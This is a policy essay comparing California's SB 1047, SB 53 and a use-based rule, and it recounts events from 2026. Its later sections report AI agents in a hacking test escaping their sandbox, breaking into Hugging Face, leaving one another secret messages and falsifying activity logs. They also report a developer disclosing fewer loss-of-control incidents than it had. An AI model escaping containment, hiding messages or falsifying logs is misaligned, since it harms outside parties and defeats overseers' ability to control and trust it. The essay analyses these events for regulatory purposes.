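The table shows how SB 1047, SB 53 and a hypothetical use-based rule would apply to five hypothetical AI systems. The use-based rule covers anyone who uses AI to make, or substantially help make, decisions about jobs, credit, housing or medical treatment. The developer of the first two systems has $10 billion in annual revenue, and the other developers have never trained a frontier model.

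| System | Training | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot that drafts emails | 3 × 10^26 operations, $250 million | Covered, with all duties | Covered, with the main duties | Not covered |
| Frontier agent skilled at hacking | 3 × 10^26 operations, $250 million | Covered; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Covered; release allowed if the developer publishes its assessment | Not covered |
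| Cheap open model near the frontier | 4.5 × 10^24 operations, $7 million | Not covered | Not covered | Only a bank, employer or other user that makes such decisions with it |
| Small biological design model | 7 × 10^24 operations, $5 million | Not covered | Not covered, and probably still not above 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| Small hiring screener | 3 × 10^11 operations, almost no cost | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

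SB 1047 and SB 53 cover the same two systems but require different things of the developer, and most of the bargaining over SB 53 was about those requirements. If the developer's revenue were $50 million, SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties, while SB 53 would impose only the basic ones.

The email chatbot and the hacking agent could also be the same model, sold to one customer with a text box and to another with tools for running software, so a law could not easily exempt one without exempting the other.

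The use-based rule handles the hiring screener well, and neither frontier law covers it. But none of the three rules addresses the danger that the cheap open model or the biological model could pose if a criminal used it. These are the small models Newsom warned about, and adding a use-based rule to SB 53 would still leave them out.

### What Newsom wrote when he signed

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, did not address his earlier objection to regulating AI by model size. He did not mention SB 1047, training compute, small models, high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data. He wrote that SB 53 built on the expert report, which he credited with giving California "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively".

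Much of the letter concerns innovation and federal regulation. Newsom said California had more leading AI companies than any other region, and he mentioned balance three times in two paragraphs. If the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as California's, he wanted the Legislature to align state law with them so that companies would not face duplicate rules.

SB 53 allows developers to follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of California's. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule that is equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that rule. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.

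In the governor's press release, the leaders of the expert group gave the law measured praise, saying it "moves us towards" the transparency they had recommended. They did not comment on its threshold.

### Why accept a size-based law in 2025?

SB 53's lighter duties may have made a crude threshold acceptable. Suppose a threshold of 10^26 operations covers ten models, eight of them harmless, and misses three dangerous ones. Under SB 1047, the developers of the eight harmless models would have paid for audits and shutdown plans. Under SB 53, they mainly have to publish documents, which costs much less.

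Neither law covers the three dangerous small models. SB 53's lighter duties therefore address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 was too broad, but not his complaint that it was too narrow. They may even strengthen his worry about a false sense of security, because SB 53 leaves the same gap and does less about the models it covers.

Another possibility is that size was never Newsom's decisive objection. According to Wiener, the governor's office took part in the talks on SB 53 but not in those on SB 1047. Wiener thanked the governor for helping to refine the bill and later said that they had worked hard on one "that he would sign", as reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Newsom could therefore have asked for a different trigger, and perhaps he did, but the law kept the 10^26 figure and dropped the audits and the larger penalties.

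The two explanations could both be true, and Newsom may also have changed his mind after the expert group found that compute could be useful as a first filter. His silence slightly favours the view that size was not decisive, because a governor who had decided that a crude threshold was good enough for a transparency law could have said so in one sentence. But signing messages are usually celebratory, and few politicians use them to revisit an old argument.

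### The first year

Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish their frameworks and follow them. The Legislature had found that the major companies already published theirs voluntarily, but the obligation to follow them was new. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

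SB 53 still allows a company to weaken its own framework, as long as it publishes the change and justifies it. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies are complying. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information about incidents, but its first report is not due until January 2027.

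In February, Wiener said it was too early to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Six months later, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Her doubt deserves some weight because she chairs the committee that analysed the bill, but the article does not report that she accused any company of a specific violation.

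### Did the 2026 incidents count?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own agents had entered outside systems.

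Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so they do not fit what happened at Hugging Face. No one was reported hurt, and Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The fourth kind, a model's deception of its own developer, is harder to rule out. The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it. KQED took this exemption to cover the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nothing in KQED's account suggests the company was trying to provoke its models into deceiving it.

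There was also evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Someone could reasonably argue that it did, because agents able to break into a company unprompted might one day break into a power grid, though a critic could answer that these agents were looking for the answers to a test.

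The state decided that the incident was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", about two weeks before METR's findings came out. His office later defended the law in general terms, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

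This gap came from SB 53's narrow list of reportable events, which Wiener had accepted in the September 2025 amendments, and not from regulating by model size. The companies involved were among the largest AI developers, which a size-based rule is supposed to select. Smaller developers may have had similar incidents that never became public, so the disclosures do not prove that only large models behave this way. But they do show that a law can cover the right developers without requiring them to report incidents like this one.

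Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, responded to critics by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The yearly review does not address their concern well, because the Department of Technology does not have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Would SB 1047 have done better?

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. He is probably right about reporting. The bill counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General, though there could still have been a dispute over whether the risk had increased enough.

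It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing these models internally. Its requirements for a safety protocol and a yearly audit might have helped. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 1047, argued that the state could by now have been working on mandatory audits and measures to prevent loss of control.

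The investigation that did take place illustrates his point about audits. OpenAI chose to let in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but limited them to 18 days of activity. It had noticed irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would still have paid the auditor, but the law would have set the auditor's task.

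Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level and wanted a national institute to oversee reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. Their complaint in 2024 that the bill's risks were hypothetical has become harder to defend now that agents acting without instructions have broken into other companies' systems, although the mass casualties that SB 1047 was written to prevent have not yet occurred.

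### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the incident. In the complaint, he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Bonta also accused the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

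Bonta based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. News accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53. The older laws apply regardless of training compute or revenue. Bonta's office had already warned in its *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* that ordinary consumer protections apply to companies that develop AI as well as those that use it.

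The Unfair Competition Law allows smaller fines than SB 53 but broader remedies. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He would have to prove 200 violations against each to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. He also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

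Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He subpoenaed the company in the autumn and still accuses it of withholding "the full universe of incidents". If he is right, California needed a formal investigation to get information that a broader reporting duty might have produced routinely.

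The suit offers some support for Newsom's veto because it shows that the state can act against a dangerous developer without a size-based law. But Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and Newsom had agreed in the veto message that California should not wait for a disaster before protecting people.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

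That would cover behaviour like the July break-in. But the wording Engadget quotes is about monitoring, and a company could monitor its models without telling the state what it found. The proposal also keeps SB 53's focus on frontier models, so it would not address small ones. OpenAI published the proposal on 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended.

In September, Newsom signed two bills related to outside checks on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency. Neither version would have made frontier developers hire an auditor or changed which models SB 53 covers. A supply of recognised auditors could still make a future audit requirement more practical, since a shortage of qualified firms was one objection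 to audits in SB 53. Wiener predicted in February that mandatory audits could return under California's next governor.
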